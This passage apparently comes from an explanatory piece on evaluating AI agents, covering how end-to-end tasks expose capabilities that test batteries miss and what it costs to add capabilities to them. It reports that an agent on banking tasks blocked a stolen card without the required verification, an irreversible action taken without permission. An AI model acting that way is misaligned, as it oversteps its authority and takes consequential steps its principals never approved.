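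End-to-end tasks can reveal capabilities that nobody thought to put on the list. If a battery predicts that an agent will finish 70% of a certain kind of job and it finishes 40%, the job may require something the battery doesn't test. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed such a gap on the banking tasks, where it blocked a stolen card without the required verification. Checking for permission before doing something irreversible would be a reasonable candidate for the list. A gap can also come from a badly designed test or from chance, so the tester should build a narrow task for the candidate capability and see whether adding it improves predictions for other agents and other jobs.

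Testing an agent on whole jobs can't reveal capabilities that those jobs never require. The shop's order records, for example, can't show how well an agent could design a pathogen or manipulate a voter. Developers of general agents therefore also need the lists of dangers, even if their test batteries predict ordinary work well.

Adding a capability to the list requires 1,200 more runs if it has 40 tasks and the tester runs six agents five times on each. That costs about $2,200 at HAL's average cost per run. The tester also has to run older agents on the new tasks before comparing new totals with old ones. Keeping a separate score for each capability reduces this cost, because adding a capability leaves the existing scores unchanged and the tester can retest only the agents that people still use.
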